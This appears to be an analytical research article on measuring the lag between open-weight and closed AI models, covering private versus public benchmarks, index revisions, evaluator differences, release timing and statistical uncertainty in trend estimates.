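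### What the 17 benchmarks show

Nine of the benchmarks are public, including the science test GPQA Diamond and the general-knowledge test MMLU. The eight private ones include FrontierMath (difficult mathematics), SimpleBench (trick questions), WeirdML and METR's measurements of task length. The researchers measured the lag with the score thresholds described earlier.

On both public and private tests, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since. The results were almost the same when only Chinese open models were counted, except before July 2024, when Chinese models were further behind than Meta's.

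The best open model of May 2026 was about as good as the best closed models of November 2025 to January 2026 on public tests, but only as good as those of July to September 2025 on private tests.

The private tests also differ from the public ones in subject. When the researchers sorted the benchmarks by skill, reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private. Open models may do worse on them because the questions are secret, the puzzles are unfamiliar, or both, and the study can't separate these explanations.

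### How reliable is the four-month difference?

Many of the early scores came from the models' own developers, as did about 70% of the results for GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent evaluator who ran all the models in a comparable way, and three of those six benchmarks were private. The fall in the lag during 2023 and 2024 is therefore less certain than its recent level.

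Some models were never tested, so the researchers had to judge for each threshold whether an untested model would have crossed it first. They left most of these judgments to Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model that also wrote nearly all the code. They overruled it in some cases, always to accept a data point it had rejected. Its reasons and the data are public, so others can check them.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had no official score on ARC-AGI-2, but CAISI had measured it at 46%. A single official score near that level would have added several lags to the private group, some of about five months and others of eight or nine. The five-month lags would be well below the private group's average, and one of the researchers agreed that such scores could affect the results.

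Two other biases probably make the private lag look longer than it is. One is the luck of first crossings, described earlier. The other is that private tests are not fully secret from closed developers. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the organization behind ARC-AGI has to send its puzzles through the developers' servers to test closed models. If this raised any closed model's score, that model crossed its thresholds too early.

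Hosting could also add to the lag. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers, where bugs can make a model perform worse than it should. Artificial Analysis now publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which it updated in November 2026.

A rough calculation suggests that hosting can't explain the whole difference. If the closed frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year, it gains five points in four months. With the slopes given earlier, losing five points of ability would lower a score of 50% to about 40% on WeirdML and to 26% on ARC-AGI. The subtle faults that the researchers worry about would not lower a score by 10 to 24 percentage points.

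### Why 95% and 97% look close

Benchmarks can also make open models appear to catch up without contamination or tuning, because scores bunch near full marks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives an example from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 96.68%. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a difference of 0.2 points means almost nothing.

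Log-odds, the term ln(p / (1 − p)) in the earlier ability formula, correct for this bunching. A score of 95% has log-odds of 2.94 and a score of 97% has 3.48, a difference of 0.53. The weaker model makes five mistakes for every three the stronger one makes. The table shows what scores the same difference in log-odds would produce on easier and harder tests.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in percentage points |
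|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 |
| 50% | 63% | 13 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

Suppose an open model scores 50% on a benchmark and a closed model scores 63%, and their successors improve equally fast in log-odds. By the time the open one reaches 95%, the gap has fallen from 13 points to 2, although the open developer has not caught up at all. If the evaluators then switch to a harder test, the gap returns to 10 or 13 points, and open models seem to have suddenly fallen behind.

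Converting a single test's scores to log-odds leaves the lag unchanged, as does any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. But when several tests are averaged, converting their scores first can change the order. If one model scores 90% and 55% on two tests and another scores 98% and 45%, the first has the higher average score (72.5% against 71.5%), but the second has the higher average in log-odds. This is one reason the blog post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* argues for measuring the lag with the ECI rather than the Intelligence Index. Its ECI chart does not show the sudden collapse in the lag that appeared in a popular chart based on the Intelligence Index.

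### The index revision of October 2026

Artificial Analysis has replaced the tests in its Intelligence Index several times, so readers can see how the same models compare on different tests. In January 2026, it removed three tests that the best models had mastered, and the top scores on the new version were 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The largest change since then came on 27 October, with version 5.0.

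On the previous version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, according to *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an article on the Belarusian technology site kv.by. On version 5.0, Opus still had 58 but Kimi had only 46, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The gap grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

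IT之家 attributes the wider gap partly to tests that are private or have hidden answers, which now make up 60% of the index. The weights that Artificial Analysis publishes add up to the same figure: 15% each for AA-Briefcase (office projects), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) and FrontierCode 2.0 (coding), 10% for CritPt and 5% for AutomationBench (business software).

But much of the index was already private before October. Artificial Analysis (2026) had doubled the private share from 20% to 40% on 4 September to keep developers from gaming the index, and raised it to 45% later that month. The October revision therefore moved only another 15% of the weight to private tests, all of it through FrontierCode 2.0.

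Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were also not yet available at the time. Moonshot had promised to release them by 4 November, and Artificial Analysis noted this. Among models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest on version 5.0, with 32 points each. They were 26 points behind Opus. On the previous version, the best downloadable model had been 12 points behind.

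| | Gap on the previous version | Gap on version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights not yet public | 3 points | 12 points |
| Best model with public weights | 12 points | 26 points |

The 12-point figure thus appears twice with different meanings. Comparing Kimi's old gap of 3 points with the new gap of 26 for released models would greatly exaggerate the effect of the revision.

The Kimi model that people can download also differs slightly from the one Artificial Analysis tested in October. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of the open-weight version, which lowered its score from 90.5% to 81% on the company's own test of recently discovered software flaws. The effect on the Intelligence Index is probably small, because only some of the index's tasks involve security.

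The gap widened further, from 12 points to 18 by late November, but this increase came from new closed models, not from new tests. Artificial Analysis announced on 28 October that one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place.

### Hidden questions or harder ones?

IT之家 concludes that the new version removed points that developers had gained by optimizing for public questions. Kimi's results on individual tests don't fit this explanation very well, because its largest reported deficits were on two new tests that are both public. On HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi scored 37% and Opus scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%.

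On FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists as private, Kimi's 25.5% nearly matched the scores of two closed models, Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%) and GPT-6 Luna (25.2%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat all three with 28%. Opus was still ahead of them, so the test may have added to Kimi's deficit against Opus. But for this test alone to account for the whole nine-point increase, Opus would have had to lead Kimi on it by 60 percentage points, about twice its lead on HLE-Diamond.

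The index weights allow a rough estimate of how much of the 12-point gap comes from public tests. HLE-Diamond contributes 3.1 points, because it counts for 10% of the index and Opus led by 31 percentage points. Terminal-Bench-Science contributes up to 4.4 points if Opus matched GPT-6 Astra, and nothing if it only matched Kimi. Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributes nothing, because Kimi led it with 67%.

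Leaving aside GDP.pdf, a document-reading test that counts for only 5%, the public tests therefore account for 3 to 7.5 points of the gap and the private ones for 4.5 to 9. Private tests make up 60% of the index, so they would account for about 7 of the 12 points if the gap were proportional to weight. That falls within the 4.5 to 9 range, so Kimi was not clearly further behind on private tests than on public ones.

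Making a benchmark harder can widen the gap between two models even if neither model changes. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of CritPt's 70 physics problems because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and the stronger one also solves 20 of the other 40 while the weaker one solves 12. On all 70 problems, they score 71% and 60%, an 11-point gap. On the remaining 40, they score 50% and 30%, a 20-point gap.

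The June revision is a useful comparison because it made the tasks harder without adding private tests. GPT-5.5 scored 55 and Kimi K2.6 scored 43 on the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In April, they had scored 60 and 54, so the gap doubled from 6 points to 12.

The table uses Kimi K3 and two closed models to check the September revisions, which did add private tests. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The last column gives the gap in log-odds, treating each index score as a percentage, which is only approximate because the index averages several tests.

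| Revision | Private share afterward | Closed and open model | Scores before | Scores after | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20% | GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 60, 54 | 55, 43 | 6 to 12 | 0.25 to 0.48 |
| September | 45% | Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 60, 57 | 50, 44 | 3 to 6 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| September | 45% | GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | 59, 57 | 47, 44 | 2 to 3 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
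| October | 60% | Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58, 55 | 58, 46 | 3 to 12 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

The September revisions more than doubled the share of private tests, yet Kimi K3 lost only one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol (13 versus 12). If Kimi's earlier score had depended heavily on knowing public questions, Kimi should have lost much more than Sol. The scores are rounded to whole points, so a gap of 3 could be anything from 2 to 4. Even so, the June revision shows that harder tasks can double the gap without any new private tests.

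Kimi K3.1 Pro's results still show a hint of benchmark tuning. It scored about 66% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, up from 13% for Kimi K3. But it was far behind the leader on Terminal-Bench-Science, which Artificial Analysis runs with the same software and format. Moonshot may have trained the model on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, or it may just have made the model better at general computer work than at science.

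The revision did not increase the lag in months in proportion to the gap in points. When its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced with version 5.0. Raschka (2026) records version 4.3.2 and version 5.0 scores separately because scores from different versions don't form one trend.

### Who runs the test, and how

Developers choose which results to publish with a new model, and they often run the tests themselves. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its own figures showed the model scoring higher than GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam (44.9% against 41.7%) and on the web-research test BrowseComp (60.2% against 54.9%), according to Mint's *What is Kimi AI?*. The model scored lower than GPT-5 on a programming test.

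Independent results were less favorable than Moonshot's. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Kimi K2 Thinking was between 145 and 146, while GPT-5 had 150. METR estimated that the model could complete about half of tasks that take people 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released nine months earlier. Moonshot's figures may well be accurate for the tests it chose, but they were a poor guide to how the model compared overall.

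Independent evaluators can also get different results for the same model, depending on the software that gives it tools, time limits and instructions. CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 79% on ARC-AGI-2, while the benchmark's own operators measured 85%. CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46%, 33 points behind its result for GPT-5.5. Comparing that 46% with the operators' figure for GPT-5.5 would make the gap 39 points.

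Artificial Analysis has found similar effects in its own tests. One of its coding tests originally gave programs 60 seconds to run, which failed some that were correct but slow, and Artificial Analysis later raised the limit to 300 seconds. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade three of its tests and corrected the grading of another. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nearly as much as the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 before the October revision.

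Closed models also do some of the grading. AA-Briefcase uses Claude, GPT and Gemini models as judges. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce any bias toward a judge's own model family. But if some remains, it can help only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because no open-weight developer has a model on the panel.

How long a model works on each problem can make a bigger difference than any of this. Many models have effort settings that trade cost against performance. On version 5.0 of the index, Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at its maximum setting than at its low one, but its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. That puts its low-effort score at about 35, well below Kimi's 46. Kimi cost about $1.98 per task on the previous version. Someone who can spend only $2 a task may therefore get more from Kimi, even though Opus is clearly ahead at its maximum setting.

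A fair comparison therefore has to state the effort setting. Models set the frontier when run at their most expensive settings, so if closed developers raise those settings faster than open developers do, the gap can widen even if what each model achieves for the same money stays the same.

### Flawed questions

Some benchmark questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, which lowers the highest score a good model can reach. Suppose that 4% of a test's questions are faulty and that every correct answer to them is marked wrong. A model that scores 93% then appears to make 7 mistakes per hundred questions, and one that scores 95% appears to make 5. Without the faulty questions, those counts fall to about 3 and 1, so the weaker model makes three times as many real mistakes even though the published scores differ by only two points.

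Artificial Analysis has corrected some of these problems. When it revised AA-Omniscience, it cut the number of questions from 6,000 to 3,000. It removed 600 questions that it had already published and others that had become too easy, fixed ambiguous or incorrect ones, and added new ones. These revisions made the test harder, more accurate and less public all at once, so a change in a model's score can't show which revision caused it.

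Some benchmark rules affect one kind of model more than another. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, 272 of which include images. Models that can't read images get only the text but still have to answer every question. This could lower the score of an open-weight model that accepts only text, but it doesn't explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's low score, since Kimi can read images.

### Can public tests still show the trend?

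In the 17-benchmark study, the lag has followed nearly the same course on public and private tests, which share no questions, and it has grown on both since January 2025. If open developers had relied increasingly on benchmark tuning, the lag on public tests should have fallen relative to the lag on private ones. Tuning and contamination therefore explain the shorter lag on public tests better than they explain changes in the lag over time.

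This argument is limited because the two groups share many of the same models, so a single strong release such as DeepSeek R1 shortens the lag in both. There are also only about 110 data points over three years, or fewer than 20 a year for each group if they are evenly spread. The researchers write that the similarity between the groups' trends suggests, but doesn't prove, that the trend is real.

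Results from public tests are most useful when analysts compare them with earlier results from the same kind of test. The 3.4-month lag that yaroslavvb reported for GLM-5.2 came from a version of the Intelligence Index that was only 20% private. Comparing it with the eight to ten months from private benchmarks would wrongly suggest a dramatic improvement. Adding four months to correct for the public questions gives a lag of a little over seven months, somewhat more than the six months CAISI found for the same model.

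Testing the same models on public and private questions from a single benchmark would measure the effect of secrecy more directly. Zapier keeps 657 tasks from its benchmark, AutomationBench, private. If open models' scores fell more than closed models' scores between the public tasks and equally difficult private ones, the larger drop would be good evidence of contamination or tuning.

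## How does the timing of releases distort the picture?

Even with perfect benchmarks, the measured lag would depend on the measurement date. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops at once, so a figure taken on release day is a low point.

Raschka's study counts Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The lag was 64 days on 4 November and 93 on 3 December. Thinking Machines released the open-weight Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, but neither beat Kimi, so the lag kept growing. If nobody releases an open model better than Kimi by 31 December, the lag will be 121 days.

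New closed models don't change this either. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google had Gemini 4 Neon out by the next day. The lag grew by one day on each of those dates, as it would have without the launches, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached Kimi's score. Better closed models widen the score gap instead. (The exception is when the best open model is level with the best closed one. The lag is then zero, and it starts to grow only when a better closed model appears.)

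The same thing happened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B. Cloutier and colleagues write that o1 reset the gap, which is true of the gap in scores. But Llama's lag on Raschka's measure grew from 71 to 122 days over those seven weeks, and would have grown just as much if OpenAI had released nothing.

### Five release-day lags and no trend

Raschka gives release-day lags for five models. The third column in this table comes from subtracting each lag from the release date.

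| Open-weight model | Weights public | First closed model at that level | Release-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

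If Kimi K3.1 Pro is taken as the latest point, the lag has barely changed since Llama and has halved since R1. If Ergo is taken instead, the lag has more than doubled since Llama. But Ergo was only the best American open-weight model, and the best in the world was 91 days behind on the day Ergo came out.

The list also has no models from between January 2025 and July 2026. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 both set records for open models on Epoch's scale during that time, so these five models are a selection of well-known releases, not a complete series.

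A new open record can only shorten the lag or leave it unchanged, so any increase in the release-day lag from one record to the next must have happened in the months between them. R1's lag of 130 days, compared with Llama's 71, therefore doesn't mean that R1 was a step backward. yaroslavvb's chart also shows only the low points, because it has one point for each record. Its line rises from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, and all of that rise took place between the two releases, on days for which the chart has no data.

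### The average over a whole cycle

Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's scale from 27 January to 19 April 2026, a full cycle from one drop in the lag to the next. The lags below are a new calculation from scores Epoch AI published in May, measured from the release of the first closed model with at least the same score.

| Date | What had happened | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Last day before Kimi K2.5 | 285 days |
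| 27 January | Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 | 173 days |
| 19 April | Last day before Kimi K2.6 | 255 days |
| 20 April | Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 | 153 days |
| 28 May | No better open model yet | 191 days |

The lag averaged 176 days in the first week after Kimi K2.5 came out, more than a month less than the 214-day average over the whole 83-day cycle. The full-cycle average is somewhat longer than the six months Epoch reports for January to May under its stricter rule.

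These numbers can support very different headlines, depending on which dates are compared. The lag fell by 102 days, or 40%, between 19 and 20 April, after growing by 82 days between 27 January and 19 April. Although both changes are real, neither is a trend. Comparing the same point in each cycle is fairer and gives a much smaller change. The release-day lag fell by 20 days from one Kimi model to the next, and the lag on the last day before a new record fell by 30 days.

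If a model's release-day lag is L₀ and the next record comes T days later, the average lag over the cycle is

L₀ + T/2.

Moonshot published the weights of its last four main models, from Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months apart. If Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its lead for twice that long, or about six months, its lag would grow from 64 days to 245 by early May 2027 and would average about five months. Another developer may well beat it sooner, but under the formula the same model can have a lag of two months on release day and an average lag of five months.

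Open models can also get closer to the frontier on average just because good ones come out more often. If record-setting open models came out every three months instead of every six, the average lag would be a month and a half shorter, even if the lag on each release day stayed the same. A chart of release-day lags would not show this improvement.

People make most claims about catching up when the lag is at its lowest. Lambert's observation that such talk returns every four to six months fits this cycle. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had undermined a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind. GLM-5.2's lag of 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index was a release-day figure. If records come every five months, the average lag is 5.9 months, so GLM-5.2's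 release didn't refute the analysts' estimate.

Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on Artificial Analysis data, gives the lag since mid-2023 as roughly three to nine months. If every record came six months after the last and was three months behind on release day, the lag would cycle through exactly this range. Some of the actual variation was a real change in the lag, but we can't tell how much from the range alone.

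### Why July 2026 looked so fast

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 followed within two days, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Artificial Analysis described these as four frontier launches in eight days. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that Thinking Machines also released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July and that Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 on 19 July. The AI company Future AGI (2026) counted nine open-weight releases in July.

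The best score didn't change during those eight days. Claude Fable 5 had led the Intelligence Index since 9 June with 60 points. Its lead shrank from four points to one, but the new runner-up was GPT-5.6 Sol, another closed model. The best model that people could download on 17 July was GLM-5.2 with 51 points, nine behind Fable 5, as it had been a month earlier. Kimi K3 scored 57, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights.

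Clusters like this one also occur by chance. If developers launched an average of three notable models a month, at random and independently of one another, then once or twice a year a launch would be followed by at least three more within eight days. Real launches probably cluster more than that, since companies watch their competitors' plans. Four launches in eight days is a rate of more than 180 a year, which nobody should expect to last.

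Bunching releases can even make the average lag longer. Suppose open developers set four records a year, and each record-setting model is three months behind on its release day. If the records are evenly spaced, the lag averages 4.5 months. If they come one month apart, followed by nine months without a record, it averages 6.5 months. The bunched launches are much more exciting, but users of open models spend more of the year with an old model.

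### Training, service and weights

A model has at least three possible release dates: when its training finished, when its developer began offering it as a service, and when its weights became public. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API users on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting to the API release instead of the weights release shortens the lag from 64 days to 52.

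The table shows how much the choice matters for this model and four others.

| Open-weight model | Alternative date | Usual lag | Lag with the alternative date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Its service began 12 days before its weights came out | 64 days | 52 days |
| Kimi K3 | Its service began 11 days before its weights came out | 95 days | 84 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, on Raschka's measure | Meta announced it 96 days before its weights came out | 71 days | −25 days |
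| DeepSeek-V3.2, on Epoch's scores | OpenAI announced o3 117 days before releasing it | 229 days | 346 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, compared with GPT-4 | OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it | 16 months | 23 months |

The 96-day delay for Llama comes from RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). Using the announcement date would put Llama 25 days ahead of the first closed model to match it, even though nobody outside Meta could download Llama yet. The row for o3 has the opposite problem, because OpenAI showed o3's results in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, and the model may have changed in between. Announcements are therefore a poor basis for dating open or closed models.

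Which date to use depends on the question. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines has to wait for the weights, and then for software that can load them, which Future AGI tracks separately. A company that only sends requests to a hosted model can start when the service opens, so it should use service dates for both open and closed models. Training dates would be best for comparing how quickly developers can build such models, but developers often don't publish them.

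Mixing service launch dates with weight release dates can change a comparison between developers. Moonshot's wait to reach 154 on Epoch's scale is 217 days if it ends on 16 July, when Kimi K3 went into service, and 228 days if it ends on 27 July, when the weights came out. Moonshot is still first at that level with the later date, but if DeepSeek's date is already the one for its weights, Moonshot's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 15 days to four.

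RedMonk finds that American developers have often taken 100 days or more to publish weights, if they published them at all, while Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days. Meta never released the weights of its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth. RedMonk thinks the delays are getting longer overall and are now more often for commercial reasons than for safety. If Chinese developers began to wait 100 days instead of 12, the lag would grow by almost three months, even if they built models as quickly as before.

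### Closed models that the public can't use

The closed frontier in these measurements includes only released models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had recently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Three days earlier, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, US security agencies had announced that AI companies had told them of such discoveries, which the agencies did not consider an immediate and widespread threat.

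This is direct evidence that the leading laboratories have capable models that no public index includes. It doesn't show how far ahead those models are, because finding a weakness in cryptography can't be converted into a lead in months the way a benchmark score can. A released model might have found some of the same weaknesses if experts had used it the same way.

Other models are in restricted use. According to RedMonk, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos publicly because it feared attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws. AISI was already testing a preview version in April 2026, at least 40 days before Fable 5 came out on 9 June. If that preview would have scored at least 323 on the Progress Index, Ergo was between seven and eight months behind the best closed model in existence, rather than slightly less than six. Epoch's table also includes AI co-mathematician,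 a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, but labels it "unreleased" and has no score for it.

When a closed laboratory holds back a model, the measured lag can shrink without any extra progress by open developers. Suppose a laboratory could release a more capable model on 1 October but waits until 1 January, and open developers match it on 1 March in either case. The measured lag is then 59 days instead of 151, and the 92-day difference comes entirely from the delay.

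The effect on the lag is delayed. The score gap is smaller from October to January than it would have been, but the lag changes only in March, when an open model reaches the level in question. If closed laboratories held back models in late 2026, the effect may therefore not appear in the lag until 2027.

Two things limit the effect. The lag starts when the first closed developer reaches a given level of capability, so one company's delay matters only until a competitor releases an equally good model. A pause by all the leading laboratories would matter much more. Open developers also learn from released closed models, partly through distillation. If they wait longer for a model to learn from, their own next model may come later too, which would offset some of the apparent catching up.

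Delays between training and release are also nothing new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it only in March 2023. The measured lag has always left out such waits, so they distort the trend only if they become longer or shorter. Measured from service to weights, the lag is

(open training date − closed training date) + open developer's wait − closed developer's wait.

The lag fell from 16 months for GPT-4's level to five or six months in early 2026. For closed developers' delays alone to explain that fall, their wait before release would have to have grown from seven months to at least 17. That is hard to believe, because these companies now release flagship models every few months. Delays could much more easily explain the difference between Kimi K3's lag of 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64, since one extra month's wait before the release of Claude Fable 5.1 would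 be enough.

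## Is the open frontier rising faster, and can a few months of data show it?

The open frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since early 2023, with no clear change in pace. A few months of data can't show whether the pace is changing, because over short windows the same scores can look like a surge, a stall or a recovery.

By Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V3 set an open-model record of 133.1 on 26 December 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B raised it to 145.8 on 25 July 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 to 146.5 on 1 December, and Kimi K2.6 to 151.6 on 20 April 2026. The speeds in the table are new calculations from these scores.

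| Window | Length | Gain | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to Qwen3-235B-A22B | 211 days | 12.7 points | 22 points a year |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B to DeepSeek-V3.2 | 129 days | 0.7 points | 2 points a year |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K2.6 | 140 days | 5.1 points | 13 points a year |
| DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2.6 | 480 days | 18.5 points | 14 points a year |

The last speed in the table is almost exactly the average for the whole period. Yet the table would have supported a claim in December 2025 that progress in open models had almost stopped, and a claim in April 2026 that it was now seven times as fast.

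### Records that the example leaves out

Open developers set four more records in those 16 months. The next table includes them, along with Epoch's uncertainty range for each score.

| Open record | Date | Score | Range | Speed since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | 130.2 to 137.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | 137.4 to 145.2 | 98 points a year |
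| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 | 11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6 to 157.1 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 | 47 |

Epoch's May table leaves the access column blank for GLM-5.1, which was not counted as open in the previous section's calculation of Kimi K2.5's lag. Counting it as open here only splits the last step in two.

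Eight records make 28 possible windows, with speeds from 2 to 98 points a year. Using only windows of at least a year narrows the range to between 8 and 14, but the starting point still matters a lot. The open frontier rose by 14 points a year from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2.6, but by 9 if the window starts with DeepSeek-R1, which came out 25 days after V3. The later start leaves out R1's jump of nearly seven points.

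New data can also change estimates of past progress. The table below compares how quickly the open frontier rose between fixed levels in two editions of Epoch's scores.

| Levels | May 2026 edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 140 to 145 | 58 days (31 points a year) | 162 days (11 points a year) |
| 145 to 150 | 269 days (7 points a year) | 152 days (12 points a year) |

The May edition shows a surge in mid-2025 followed by a slump, while the September edition shows a steady pace. Most of the difference comes from Qwen3-235B-A22B, which lost a single point between the editions and fell just below 145. That moved the date when open models reached 145 from July to November. GLM-5.1 also gained a little and crossed 150 two weeks before Kimi K2.6.

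The September scores extend the series to Kimi K3, which took the open frontier past 154 when its weights came out on 27 July 2026. The open frontier took 111 days to climb from 150 to 154, a rate of 13 points a year, compared with an average of 15 points a year from 130 to 154. On this scale, Kimi K3 roughly continued the existing trend, though it drew a lot of attention.

### How uncertain is a speed?

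If two scores each have an independent error with standard deviation s, and the models came out T years apart, the standard error of the speed between them is

s × √2 / T.

A fixed error in the scores therefore matters more as the window gets shorter. The ranges in Epoch's table are too wide to use directly for s, because much of the uncertainty shifts the scores of all recent models up or down together. If we assume instead that each score has an independent error of 2 points, the 95% ranges for the four speeds are as follows:

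| Window | Speed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 | 12 to 32 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B to DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 | −14 to 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K2.6 | 13 | −1 to 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2.6 | 14 | 10 to 18 |

All four ranges include 14 points a year, so the surge, the stall and the recovery could all be noise around a constant speed. The negative values are impossible for a true frontier, which never falls. They appear because two scores a few months apart give an imprecise estimate of its speed.

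Fitting a line through several scores uses more of the data than comparing two endpoints. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores around the line, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where tᵢ is the release date of model i in years and t̄ is the average date. For n models spaced evenly over T years, the sum under the root equals T² × n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1)). A longer window helps twice, because it spreads the dates further apart and usually contains more models.

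Suppose open developers set a record every two months and σ is 2 points.

| Window | Records | Standard error of the slope | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 points a year | ±10.5 |
| 12 months | 7 | 2.3 points a year | ±4.4 |
| 24 months | 13 | 0.9 points a year | ±1.7 |

A measured speed of 14 points a year over six months is consistent with a true speed anywhere from 3.5 to 24.5 points a year. Extending the window to two years cuts the error to about a sixth.

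Acceleration is harder to detect than speed because it is the difference between two slopes, each measured with error. With six months of data on each side of a suspected change, the margin of error on that difference is about ±15 points a year. If the open frontier's speed doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, an analyst would still miss the change more than half the time. With a year of data on each side, the margin falls to about ±6, and an analyst would detect a speedup from 14 to 21 roughly 60% of the time. An announcement of acceleration based on one spring's releases is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

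### Why records are worse than ordinary data

The formula assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Records break both assumptions.

A model sets a record partly by being good and partly by getting a lucky score. If evaluators test two equally good models whose scores each have an error of 2 points, the higher score is on average 1.1 points too high. With four models, it is 2.1 points too high. Open developers could therefore seem to speed up just because more of them release models. If the number of contenders rose from one to four within half a year, luck alone would add about 2 points to the record, which would look like an extra 4 points a year.

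A record score inflated by luck also makes the following months look slow, because the next model has to beat that inflated score. Qwen3-235B-A22B may be an example. If its score had been the only one to change between May and September, the rate of improvement before it would fall from 22 points a year to 20, and the rate after it would rise from 2 to 5.

Successive records also depend on one another. Each has to be higher than the last, so a score that is too high stands as the record until another model passes it. Related models can also share strengths and weaknesses. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and Moonshot made both Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. Eight records from four companies therefore contain less information than eight unrelated measurements, so the true margins of error are wider than the formula gives.

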